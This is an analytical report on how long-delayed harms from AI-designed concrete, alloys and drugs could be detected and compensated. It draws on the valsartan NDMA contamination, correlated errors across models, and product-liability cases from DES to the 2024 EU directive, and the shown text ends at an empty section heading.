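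Heating can also make the wrong process look important. In an invented example, a plastic can fail through either of two processes. At 65 °C, one with an activation energy of 0.9 eV destroys it in one year, and another with 0.3 eV would take three years. The laboratory sees only the faster process and correctly calculates that it would take 63 years at 25 °C. But cooling slows the other process much less, so it destroys the plastic in about 12 years at 25 °C, about 50 years earlier than predicted. A hot test can also cause the opposite error, leading a company to reject a good product because the heat melted it or broke it down in ways that would never occur in use.

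Blomquist explains that steady heat during tests tended to dry Takata's propellant, which prevented the damage. The standard stress tests alternated between hot and cold, but they also missed the problem because the propellant dried during the hot phase and the very cold air that followed carried almost no moisture. The damage required both moisture and repeated warming. Once investigators knew this, they could reproduce it by dampening the propellant before cycling the temperature. NGIS put some inflators through 1,920 four-hour cycles, or 320 days of testing, but according to Blomquist, the damage in laboratory samples was similar, not identical, to the damage in old inflators.

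The fan disk shows another limit. Tests on sound samples measure how the material ages but provide little information about a rare flaw in one disk of a batch.

### AI-designed materials already in use

Concrete is probably the most important case so far, because builders use so much of it and expect it to last for decades. Cement production causes roughly 8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so producers have a strong reason to replace part of the cement with materials such as fly ash (from coal power stations) and slag (from steelmaking). There are too many possible mixes to test them all.

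In *Accelerated Design and Deployment of Low-Carbon Concrete for Data Centers* (2022), researchers from the University of Illinois, Meta and the concrete supplier Ozinga described training a generative model on a small public dataset of concrete recipes and strengths to propose new mixes. They tested five of these mixes in the laboratory, and all were stronger than required. Ozinga then used its own experience to adapt the recipes to local materials, and builders used one in a Meta data centre in DeKalb, Illinois.

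Meta later worked with the cement company Amrize and the University of Illinois on a different method, Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the strength of untried concrete mixes and how uncertain each prediction is, and the software uses both to suggest which mix to test next. In 2025 the partners announced that they had used one of the resulting mixes at Meta's data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota.

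The published work on these mixes deals mainly with carbon emissions and the concrete's strength in the first weeks after pouring. The usual benchmark is strength at 28 days, but designers commonly plan for a building to last at least 50 years. By December 2026 the concrete in DeKalb was only about five years old.

Early strength tests can miss slow failures. In north-eastern Connecticut, thousands of house foundations built from 1983 onwards have cracked, often after ten to twenty years or more. State investigators linked the damage to pyrrhotite in stone from one quarry. This iron mineral reacts with water and oxygen and makes the concrete swell, but too slowly for a strength test at 28 days to reveal the problem.

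The data centres are less worrying, partly because builders have used fly ash and slag for decades and engineers know many of the trade-offs. These materials often help concrete resist salt but can let carbon dioxide penetrate faster, which eventually exposes the steel inside to rust. A dry indoor floor is also a fairly mild environment. The risk would be greater if a model recommended an unfamiliar ingredient or if builders used the same recipe in a bridge.

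A high-strength aluminium alloy for 3D printing has also reached the market. Researchers at HRL Laboratories in California used software from the AI company Citrine Informatics to search thousands of combinations for particles that would stop the metal from cracking as it solidified. They published the result in *Nature* in 2017 and began selling the alloy powder in 2019, with NASA as the first customer. The search relied largely on matching crystal structures in a database, so some engineers would call it data mining rather than AI.

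The alloy would be easier to trace than the concrete. It has a distinctive composition, and HRL registered it as 7A77. An investigator with a broken part could identify the alloy, find the maker and read in the *Nature* paper how software had helped to choose the particles. To find other parts from the same batch of powder, the investigator would still need the records of whoever printed them.

Concrete, like asbestos insulation, carries no serial number once it is in a building. The American standard for ready-mixed concrete requires a delivery ticket with each truckload, giving the plant, the date and a code for the mix, but not the method used to design the mix. To trace a cracked floor to a model, an investigator would need the builder's record of where each truckload went, the ticket, the supplier's recipe for that code and a record of which model version proposed it. The investigator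 would also need a record of any changes the supplier made, such as Ozinga's adaptations in DeKalb. A change in the source of the fly ash could matter as much as the recipe, just as a change in manufacturing contaminated the blood-pressure drug valsartan.

Meta has published the code for its Bayesian method, which would help someone rerun it if the original data and settings also survived. Other mixes may be harder to trace, because companies such as Concrete.ai sell similar software to concrete producers, who adjust their recipes often, and there is no public list of the buildings that contain the resulting concrete. Decades later, a laboratory could still drill a core from a floor and estimate how much cement, slag and fly ash it contains, but the core wouldn't reveal how the recipe was chosen.

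## Faults that spread to many products from one source

Reporting databases and registries mostly count harms one product at a time. A fault in an ingredient, factory process or piece of software that many companies use may harm each product's users too slightly to stand out in any single count. A shared-model fault is one AI model's error that passes into many products made by different organisations. The closest precedent is a chemical mistake that reached millions of people through the blood-pressure drug valsartan.

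### How a carcinogen got into valsartan

Many companies sell generic valsartan, but they buy the active ingredient from far fewer chemical manufacturers. One was Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical in China. N-nitrosodimethylamine contamination appeared in its valsartan around July 2012, after a change in the manufacturing process, according to Mansouri, Botton and colleagues (2022), in *N-nitrosodimethylamine-Contaminated Valsartan and Risk of Cancer*.

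The change affected the step that builds a tetrazole, a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom. Workers added sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent, and in acid the nitrite became nitrous acid. The solvent contained a little dimethylamine, either as an impurity or from breakdown of the solvent. According to *Rapid and efficient high-performance liquid chromatography analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine impurity in valsartan*, the nitrous acid and dimethylamine reacted to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). NDMA causes cancer in rats so reliably that researchers use it to produce tumours for drug experiments. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes it as a probable human carcinogen.

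The contamination went unnoticed for six years because routine quality tests look for impurities that chemists expect, and nobody expected NDMA. Analysts found it in 2018 while testing for something else. On 5 July the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced a recall, and Japan's health ministry reported the contamination a day later. The recall affected about 40% of German valsartan patients, according to *Hypertension trials update*. The most contaminated tablet that the FDA reported held 20.19 micrograms of NDMA (*Estimated Cancer Risks Associated with Nitrosamine Contamination in Commonly Used Medications*), about 210 times the agency's interim daily limit.

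Once chemists had identified the reaction, regulators could look for it elsewhere. *A collaborative study of the impact of N-nitrosamines presence and ARB recall* describes how the EMA's finding about tetrazole rings led to a review of valsartan's whole drug class and to further recalls. About 15 million patients had prescriptions for valsartan or its relative losartan at the time, according to *Metformin drugs under simulated gastric conditions can generate high nitrite-dependent levels*, though many of their tablets were uncontaminated. In 2019 and 2020 the search also led laboratories to find NDMA in the heartburn drug ranitidine and the diabetes drug metformin, where it had other causes. Ranitidine, for example, can itself break down into NDMA.

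Patients' reports played no part in the discovery. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of the FDA's database in which reports of cancer with valsartan jumped in July and August 2018, just after the recall, and then fell back. Reports rose because people had heard about the recall, not because the drug had suddenly become more dangerous.

### What the cancer studies found

Three European groups compared cancer rates in people who had taken contaminated valsartan with rates in people who had taken clean valsartan for the same conditions. They could do this because pharmacy records showed which manufacturer's tablets each patient had received. *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food* summarises the Danish study, by Anton Pottegård and colleagues. The German study is *N-Nitrosodimethylamine-Contaminated Valsartan and the Risk of Cancer* (2021). The French study, by Mansouri and colleagues,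 is the largest. The hazard ratios below compare cancer rates over time and can be interpreted much like relative risks.

| Country | Valsartan users | Hazard ratio, any cancer | Hazard ratio, liver cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5,150 | 1.09 (0.85 to 1.41) | too few cases to study |
| Germany | about 780,000 | no increase | 1.16 |
| France | 1.4 million | 0.99 (0.98 to 1.00) | 1.12 (1.04 to 1.22) |

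The Danish study recorded only 302 cancers, too few to detect a 12% increase in any kind of cancer. The two large studies had similar results for liver cancer, the main cancer that NDMA causes in rats. The French figure for liver cancer was higher, at 1.22, among people who had taken valsartan for at least three years.

Other results fit less well. In the French study, Mansouri and colleagues found no sign that higher doses of valsartan, which should have carried more NDMA, did more harm. They also found 10% more melanoma among users exposed to NDMA, which the German study did not, and which may reflect differences in exposure to sunlight. Their estimate of the harm is also higher than the EMA expected. They estimate 3.7 extra liver cancers and 5.8 extra melanomas a year per 100,000 users, or 57 cases over six years. The EMA had expected about 22 extra cancers over the entire lifetimes of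 100,000 people who took the highest dose of the most contaminated valsartan for six years. Either people are more sensitive to NDMA than the EMA assumed, or part of the French excess has another cause.

A Korean study from July 2026 gives unstable results. In its *Supplementary Table 10*, users of valsartan contaminated with NDMA had 6.9% more cancer than the comparison group before the researchers matched similar patients, and 14.6% more afterwards. A group classed as "eventually NDMA-unexposed" also had 4.9% more before matching, which NDMA cannot explain.

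Even if the whole French excess in liver cancer is real, nobody can say which patients it includes. With a relative risk of 1.12, the probability that NDMA caused an exposed patient's liver cancer is 0.12/1.12, or about 11%. NDMA would account for roughly 160 of the 1,473 liver cancers among exposed patients. Examining a tumour would not show whether NDMA from the drug caused it, since people also take in NDMA from processed meat, tobacco and alcohol. The French database did not record which batch each patient received, so the researchers could not calculate anyone's dose. The median follow-up was about four years, which is short for a cancer, so the final number of cases may be quite different.

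### One model or many

If an AI system for planning chemical synthesis had recommended the nitrite step to ten manufacturers, the result would have been much the same as with valsartan. But the manufacturers might have been making unrelated drugs, and regulators would have had no common supplier to trace.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this kind of dependence in 2021, using hiring as their example. An algorithm may judge applicants better than any single employer does, so each employer gains by adopting it. Yet the employers may make worse choices overall once they all use it, because an applicant whom the algorithm underrates gets no second opinion. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues took up the related idea that models built from the same parts, such as the same training data, will tend to produce the same outcomes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*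 (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calls this the component-sharing hypothesis.

Sharing a model can reduce the average number of faulty products, but it also makes it more likely that many will be faulty at once. Suppose twenty drugs each have a 5% chance of carrying a hidden hazard. On average one will be faulty, whether the companies' errors are independent or all come from one model. If the shared model is better and cuts the chance to 3%, the average falls to 0.6. But there could then be a 3% chance that one shared error makes all twenty drugs faulty, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent.

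Using different models would help only if they made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this on more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

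Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at what happens when one language model checks another. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The same formula applies to two toxicity models. If each misses 20% of hazardous compounds and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family, both will miss nearly 10%. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, at which both would still miss about 8%. If the second model were slightly less accurate and missed 25%, that share would rise to 9.5%. In the experiments, mixing families made almost no difference. The models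 shared 8.9% of possible mistakes instead of 9.8% under one method of reading their judgements, and slightly more than before under another.

These are language models answering questions. Chemistry models might behave differently, and the evidence about them is more indirect. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared how 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins encode their inputs. The encodings were often similar, and on structures unlike the training data nearly all the models produced similar, uninformative encodings. That is worrying because a second opinion would be most useful on unfamiliar structures. But similar encodings need not mean similar errors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also objects that the team did not calibrate its similarity scores against random pairs of models,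 and cites another study that found almost no overlap between two model families that Edamadaka and colleagues had reported as closely aligned.

Two companies could buy materials software from different vendors and still get the same wrong answer, because the underlying models can share the same weaknesses. *UniFFBench* (2025) tested models that predict the forces between atoms and found that every one was accurate for bonds involving oxygen and often worse for bonds that were rare in a widely used training set, which contains mostly oxides. Such models also inherit the approximations in the quantum calculations they learn from. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) finds that these approximations are often the main source of disagreement with experiments.

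### What toxicity models predict well, and what they don't

*Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) tested about twenty toxicity models on the same data. In the most realistic test, the models learned from older compounds and then predicted the toxicity of newer ones. The scores below give the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic compound above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

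| What the model predicts | Scores of the five best models on newer compounds |
|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria (the Ames test) | 84% to 88% |
| Liver injury from drugs | 73% to 78% |
| Tumours in rodents | 65% to 71% |

The models did best on the Ames test, probably because it is a controlled laboratory test in which few things vary. Of these three outcomes, they did worst on cancer, which is also the slowest to appear.

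*LMF-CP* (Zhu, He and Liang, 2026) reports a higher score for cancer, 83%, using a model that combines four descriptions of each molecule. But the test compounds came from the same dataset as the training compounds, which made them easier to predict than newer compounds would be, and the model still missed 21% of the carcinogens. A model can also rank compounds well but classify them poorly. *ToxLens* (2026) had a ranking score of 82% on a set of short laboratory assays, but its toxic-or-safe classifications had a correlation of only 0.34 with the truth, where 1 would be perfect.

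All of these cancer models predict the results of animal studies, not whether a person will develop a tumour fifteen years after taking a drug, because no large dataset links thousands of molecules to human cancers that far ahead. A chemical that causes cancer in people but not in rats would be labelled "safe" in the training data, and every model trained on those data would tend to repeat the mistake.

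A better toxicity model would not have prevented the valsartan contamination. These models assess the molecule that someone enters, and the problem was a contaminant, NDMA, rather than valsartan itself. Almost any of them would classify NDMA as dangerous, but someone would first have had to suspect that it was in the tablets.

### When a prediction replaces a test

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with antibody drugs. The possible replacements included AI models that predict toxicity, as well as human cells and miniature organs grown in the laboratory. The agency hoped to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years.

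The first AI tool of this kind has since entered the agency's review programme for new methods. Reuters' *US FDA to review AI-based tool to predict drug-related liver damage* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 the FDA accepted a letter of intent for a "digital liver" that estimates whether a drug will injure the liver. The tool compares a new compound's structure with those of older drugs whose risk doctors already know. Acceptance is the first of three steps, and the FDA intends the predictions to complement other evidence. Better tools are needed, since the agency says current models do not accurately identify the risk to people. Its own earlier model, DeepDILI, was trained on drugs approved before 1997 and was right about 70% of the time on later ones, according to FDA slides.

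If the digital liver passes all three steps, any drug company may use it for the approved purpose. This is efficient, but many companies could then rely on the same tool and miss the same harms. Imagine 100 drug programmes, five of which involve a compound that injures the liver by the same unfamiliar route. An animal study that detects such injuries 80% of the time would probably catch four of the five. A model might also catch 80% of liver toxins in general but be unable to detect injuries by this route. It would then clear all five compounds, and its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

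Companies have the most to gain from replacing the slowest tests. A standard cancer study takes about two years and uses some 500 rodents, according to *Recent advances in AI-based toxicity prediction for drug discovery*. Since 2022, international guidelines have let companies argue from other evidence that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful. Regulators do not accept an AI prediction alone as a substitute for the study, but it could become part of a company's argument. Yet the models in the benchmark predicted cancer less well than liver injury or bacterial mutations.

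### Adding up reports across products

Analysts can look for a shared fault by pooling reports about all the products that might contain it. Drugs with the same mechanism often cause the same harm. Doctors first linked tuberculosis to infliximab, for example, and later recognised it as a risk of every drug that blocks the same inflammatory protein.

*Strengthening Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance by Using International Nonproprietary Name (INN) Stems* (Balocco, Aronson and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping drugs by stem, the part of the name that shows a drug's type, such as "-statin" or "-coxib". An analyst would work out the usual side effects of drugs with a given stem, then check whether a new drug with that stem departs from them. Cerivastatin shows why this could help. All statins can damage muscle, but cerivastatin caused 3.16 deaths from muscle breakdown per million prescriptions,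 compared with 0.19 for the other statins. The paper has only one illustrative case study, so it does not establish that the method would find harms sooner. One weakness it lists is that some old stems mix drugs that work differently, and another is that the first drug with a new stem has nothing to be compared with.

Name stems would not have isolated the valsartan contamination, because clean and contaminated tablets had the same name. They also would not group drugs of different types that one AI model had helped to make, so analysts would have to group those drugs by model. Suppose an AI model designed ten drugs for different companies, and each drug has 1,000 reports in a database. Among 500,000 reports about other drugs, 1,000 (0.2%) mention a particular cancer, so each of the ten drugs would normally have two such reports. If a hidden fault doubles that number to four, the reporting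 odds ratio (ROR) for each drug is 2.0, but four reports are too few to rule out chance for any one drug.

| Reports in the analysis | Cancer reports | ROR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty drug | 4 of 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.75 to 5.36 |
| All ten drugs, all faulty | 40 of 10,000 | 2.0 | 1.46 to 2.75 |
| All ten drugs, only four faulty | 28 of 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.96 to 2.04 |
| Only the four faulty drugs | 16 of 4,000 | 2.0 | 1.22 to 3.29 |

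Pooling data on all ten drugs reveals the fault if they all have it, but if only four do, the six unaffected drugs dilute the excess harm until it can't be detected. The analyst would have to know what distinguishes the four. Perhaps their companies used an earlier version of the model, or relied on its toxicity predictions instead of running laboratory tests as the others did. A registry would be of limited use if it recorded which model was used for each drug, but not the version or task.

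Pooling has two other problems. If analysts checked 200 models against 1,000 illnesses, chance alone could put thousands of the 200,000 pairs above the usual threshold, so the analysts would need a stricter threshold or a specific suspicion to test. Pooling also works only if the faulty drugs cause the same illness. NDMA is one substance with one main target organ in animals. A model that fails to detect reactive breakdown products, however, might let through one drug that damages the liver and another that damages the skin, and a count of either illness alone would not connect them.

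### Would ordinary testing catch a shared error?

Drug developers can reasonably reply that a model's mistake is only a hypothesis until someone makes the compound, and that chemists then test it in cells and animals, and doctors test it in people. This argument is strong when harms appear quickly, and a shared fault may even be easier to find than an isolated one. Suppose ten drugs all cause a severe reaction in one patient in 2,000 within weeks, and each company tests its drug on 2,000 people. The chance of no cases is 37% in any one trial, but about 1 in 22,000 across all ten. Somebody would still have to compare the trials, because each company would see only about one case on average and could easily dismiss it as bad luck.

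The argument fails for a harm that begins ten years after the first dose, because one-year trials would miss it no matter how many were run. Rodent cancer studies are the main exception, because they last two years, which is most of a rat's life. But regulators generally don't require them for drugs that people take only briefly, such as COVID-19 pills. They also aren't independent of the models, which were trained to identify carcinogens using results from the same kind of study.

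Testing before approval also cannot catch a fault that enters afterwards. When Zhejiang Huahai changed its process for making valsartan, the drug had been on sale since the 1990s, and makers of generic drugs do not repeat the original animal studies and large trials. They rely on chemical tests of each batch, and for six years those tests did not check for NDMA. Errors from an AI system that recommends changes to a factory process would also enter after approval, when the only remaining safeguard may be tests for impurities that somebody has already thought of.

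## What lawsuits over delayed harm show

People who sue over a delayed harm often do so after pharmacies have thrown away the prescription records and employers have closed. Judges still have to decide for one side, even when a scientist could leave the question open for lack of evidence. Court cases therefore show which proof tends to disappear and what judges accept in its place. They are a poorer guide to whether a product is dangerous, because juries have sometimes blamed a drug for harm that, according to the evidence, it did not cause.

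### Two hundred possible makers

Judith Sindell's mother took DES to prevent a miscarriage. According to Sindell's complaint, surgeons later removed a malignant tumour from her bladder, and she needed constant monitoring for precancerous growths. She sued eleven drug companies in California but could not identify which, if any, had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, pharmacists had supplied whichever brand was in stock, and the makers kept no records of patients. The trial court dismissed her claims, as most American courts had done in similar cases.

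In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a rule from a case about a hunting accident. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and one of them had hit his eye. The court had held both liable unless either could clear himself. In *Sindell*, the court decided that this rule did not fit DES, because only five companies were in the appeal and the one responsible might not be among them.

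The judges voted four to three to use sales figures instead. Sindell would have to sue companies that had together sold a substantial share of the DES used to prevent miscarriage. Each company would then pay her damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved it had not made her mother's pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

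Under this rule, a company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award. In any one case it would probably be paying for another company's pills, but over thousands of cases it would pay for roughly the harm its own pills caused. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected to making a company pay when it had most likely played no part in the injury. New York's highest court went further in 1989 and refused to excuse even companies that could prove they had not made the pills that caused the injury.

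*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) includes market-share liability among the existing doctrines that courts might apply to harms from AI systems. The doctrine would probably fit badly if the record of which model cleared a toxic drug had been lost. DES was the same chemical whoever made it, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of its share of the harm. But one of three toxicity models might miss a hazard that the other two detect, and their market shares would not show which one had missed it.

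### Several employers, one cancer

British courts faced a similar gap in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the claimants had developed mesothelioma after inhaling asbestos dust in more than one job. Doctors could not tell whether a single fibre or many had triggered the cancer, or in which job the claimant had inhaled them. Each employer could argue that another employer's dust might have caused the cancer, so all of them would escape liability under the but-for test. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled that a claimant need only show that an employer had wrongfully and materially increased the risk.

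Four years later, in *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the same court decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. A victim would receive only part of the damages if some of those employers had gone bankrupt. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma cases within three months. As the UK Supreme Court later summarised the rule, each employer who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of dust is liable for all the damages.

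A 2011 case concerned Enid Costello, who had worked in a factory office. The trial judge found that dust from the factory had raised her risk of cancer by only 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general air. On those figures alone, the probability that the factory caused her cancer was about 15%. The judges in the 2011 case still ruled unanimously for her family, according to *Sienkiewicz v Greif* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

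Judges have kept this rule narrow. In *Barker*, the House of Lords recalled that it had narrowly refused to apply a similar principle to medical negligence in general. In a 1988 case, doctors gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he went blind, but four other conditions common in premature babies could also have blinded him. The Lords would not assume that the oxygen had caused his blindness. A patient whose liver failed after taking an AI-designed drug would be in much the same position, because viruses, alcohol and other drugs can also cause liver failure.

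### Bendectin and the doubled risk

In the DES and asbestos cases, the disease indicated which product was responsible, but not which company had supplied it. When the illness is common, the claimant has to use statistics to prove that the product caused it. Because causation must be shown to be more likely than not, some American judges have required evidence that the product at least doubles the risk (a relative risk, or RR, of 2).

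The best-known example is Bendectin, a morning sickness pill sold in the United States from 1956. Thalidomide, another pill for pregnant women, had caused severe limb defects, so parents whose children had similar defects suspected Bendectin. About 2,000 families sued. Some juries awarded large sums, and in 1983 the maker, Merrell Dow, stopped selling the drug because of the cost of lawsuits and insurance.

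But more than 30 published human studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not shown that Bendectin caused birth defects. The rate of birth defects did not fall after Bendectin left the market, but more pregnant women went into hospital with severe vomiting. In 2013 the FDA approved a new pill with the same two active ingredients. William McBride, an Australian doctor who had helped to show that thalidomide caused birth defects, was one of the families' expert witnesses. An Australian tribunal later found that he had falsified research on a related type of drug.

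In one Bendectin case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that judges must check whether an expert's methods are scientifically reliable before a jury hears the testimony. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges held that the families needed studies showing that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of limb defects. None of the families' experts could say that it did. Part of the families' evidence was that the drug's chemical structure resembled that of substances known to harm embryos. Toxicity models make predictions in much the same way, so if a claimant in 2040 ran a suspect drug through one and got a warning, a court might give that warning little weight.

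A strict threshold has odd results near the line. Imagine 1,000 users of a drug who all have the same disease:

| Relative risk | Cases the drug caused, by the usual formula | Cases compensated under a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 474 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 524 | 1,000 |

No user of contaminated valsartan who developed liver cancer could win on the statistics alone, since the French study's RR was only 1.12. Other courts treat the RR as one piece of evidence among several. In 1992, New Jersey's highest court revived a claim over the colon cancer of a man who had since died, although the RR for asbestos was only about 1.55. An expert had blamed asbestos and noted that the man had none of the other known risk factors. Ruling out other causes helps only when doctors know what they are and can check for them.

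### When lawsuits bring out the evidence

American courts can force a company to hand over internal documents before a trial. In the 1970s, lawyers for asbestos workers obtained letters from the 1930s in which executives of two manufacturers agreed that the less people heard about the dangers of asbestos, the better. The letters changed the lawsuits because they showed what the companies had known. Doctors had published strong evidence of the harm years before the lawyers obtained the letters, so the letters did not reveal it.

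A lawsuit over PFOA is a better example of litigation that detected a harm. PFOA is one of the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS, and DuPont had used it to make Teflon in West Virginia since 1951. In 1999 a farmer named Wilbur Tennant sued the company because his cattle were dying. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, went through the company's files and learned that DuPont had found PFOA in local tap water in 1984 and had not told residents. He sent the evidence to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2001.

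DuPont settled a second lawsuit in 2004 and, as part of the settlement, paid for a study of about 69,000 residents. Both sides agreed on three independent epidemiologists to judge the results. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had promised not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it, so later claimants had to prove only that it had caused their own. The lawsuit produced the kind of health data a registry would collect, but only about half a century after the exposure began.

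Lawsuits over valproate, an epilepsy drug, began after doctors had identified its harms but before European regulators fully reviewed it. French doctors linked the drug to spina bifida in 1982, and later research showed that it also harmed brain development. Children exposed in the womb have about a one in ten chance of a malformation, and 30% to 40% have developmental problems. In Britain, a group action against the maker, Sanofi, collapsed in 2010 when the families lost their legal aid. Marine Martin, a French mother of two affected children, founded a group for such families in 2011 and went to court in 2012. The European Medicines Agency began a full review in 2013 and recommended tighter restrictions in 2014. The lawsuits may not have prompted the review, because large studies of children's intelligence had appeared in the same period.

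Lawsuits can also keep evidence from the public. In 1933 the asbestos company Johns-Manville settled with eleven sick workers on condition that their lawyer bring no more such cases. Companies still often settle on confidential terms. Lawsuits produce false alarms too. For years the Bendectin litigation would have looked to an outsider much like litigation over a dangerous drug.

### When the clock starts and stops

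Every legal system limits how long people have to sue. In most American states the period is a few years, and for hidden injuries it usually starts when the person discovers the harm or reasonably should have discovered it. Sindell sued within a year of learning that DES was dangerous. New York once counted the period from exposure, so some people lost the right to sue before they fell ill. In 1986 the state changed the rule and gave people injured by DES, asbestos and three other substances a year to bring claims that had expired.

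A statute of repose, or long-stop, is harsher because it runs from a fixed event, such as the sale of the product, whether or not anyone is ill. In 2009, landowners in Asheville, North Carolina, learned that chemicals from a former electronics plant had contaminated their well water. The company had sold the site in 1987, and the state's long-stop was ten years. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the landowners had sued too late.

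These laws differ widely between states, and some states have none. Texas has a 15-year limit for products but exempts diseases whose symptoms take longer than that to appear. Tennessee generally allows ten years from the first purchase but treats asbestos and silicone breast implants differently. Lawmakers can write exceptions like Tennessee's only for harms they already know about, so the first victims of a new harm would be too late to sue.

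### The new European rules

The European Union is about to change its rules on all of these points. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer that took every reasonable care must still compensate people injured by its defective product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive, as corrected in May, covers products first marketed after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

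Injured people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom they could hold liable. The final deadline remains ten years after the product went on the market, but it extends to 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for the person to sue within ten. The women in the first DES study fell ill 15 to 22 years after exposure, so the ten-year limit would have barred all their claims, while the 25-year limit would have allowed them if the women had sued promptly. Many people with mesothelioma would still be too late, because the disease often takes longer than 25 years to appear.

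The extension does not cover property damage, so a homeowner whose foundations cracked after fifteen years, as happened to many in Connecticut, could not use the directive. It also does not help people injured by older products. EU Law Analysis (2025) describes a French case that raised the question of whether the old ten-year limit violates the right to an effective remedy when an illness develops gradually.

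If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the company has to disclose only evidence it has, and the directive does not itself require anyone to keep a design model's logs for 25 years.

Other presumptions help with causation. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. According to DataGuidance, judges will decide case by case what is too complex. Examples in the directive's preamble include the link between a medicine and a later illness, and a link that the claimant could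 prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Claimants may still find it hard to show that a causal link is likely when the disease is common and the RR is small.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Terfenadine's maker might have succeeded with this defence for pills it sold in 1985. AI could make the defence harder to use. If a widely available toxicity model would have flagged a compound in 2027, a claimant could argue that the hazard was discoverable, even if the company never ran the model. No court has yet decided whether a model's prediction counts as scientific knowledge for this defence.

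Countries may restrict or remove this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update from late summer 2026, reports that Finland will keep excluding it and that Hungary limits it for medicines that patients have used as instructed. It also reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had fully written the directive into national law, while twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no visible progress. Some countries will almost certainly miss the 9 December deadline. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that a consultation in Austria closed on 12 November, but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, and that Bulgaria's government had not sent one by 27 November. Until a country writes the directive into its law, people injured there generally cannot rely on it in a claim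 against a private company.

### When an approved label blocks a claim

American law took a different direction in June 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Roundup's maker, Monsanto, for failing to warn him, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million. The verdict did not settle whether glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, causes cancer. The EPA has repeatedly concluded that it is unlikely to, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as a probable carcinogen in 2015.

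In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against Durnell. The majority reasoned that a company must use the label the EPA approved and that federal law forbids states from adding to it, so a state court cannot punish the company for leaving out a cancer warning. Durnell had asked what would happen if a danger was discovered only after approval. The majority answered that companies must report new evidence of harm to the EPA, that the agency reviews each pesticide every 15 years and can demand a new label at any time, and that anyone can petition it to act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that the federal and state duties were the same and that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy.

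The ruling gives the regulator more of the work on late harms that juries had been doing. Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and tens of thousands were still pending, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). Claims on other grounds, such as defective design, can continue. Michael Herz, the law professor who wrote the article, considers the ruling narrow, but the law firm Dechert expects it to help makers of other products with similar federal labelling rules, including over-the-counter drugs.

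The US Supreme Court decided in 2009 that patients can generally sue the maker of a brand-name prescription drug over its warnings, because the company can strengthen them without waiting for the FDA. In 2011 it ruled that patients cannot sue the maker of a generic copy over its warnings, because that company must use the brand's label. Slow harms may appear only after a drug has been on sale for fifteen years, when its patents have often expired and most of its users take generics. An American who fell ill only after taking the generic version of an AI-designed drug might therefore have no claim over the missing warning.

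### Suing over an AI-designed drug

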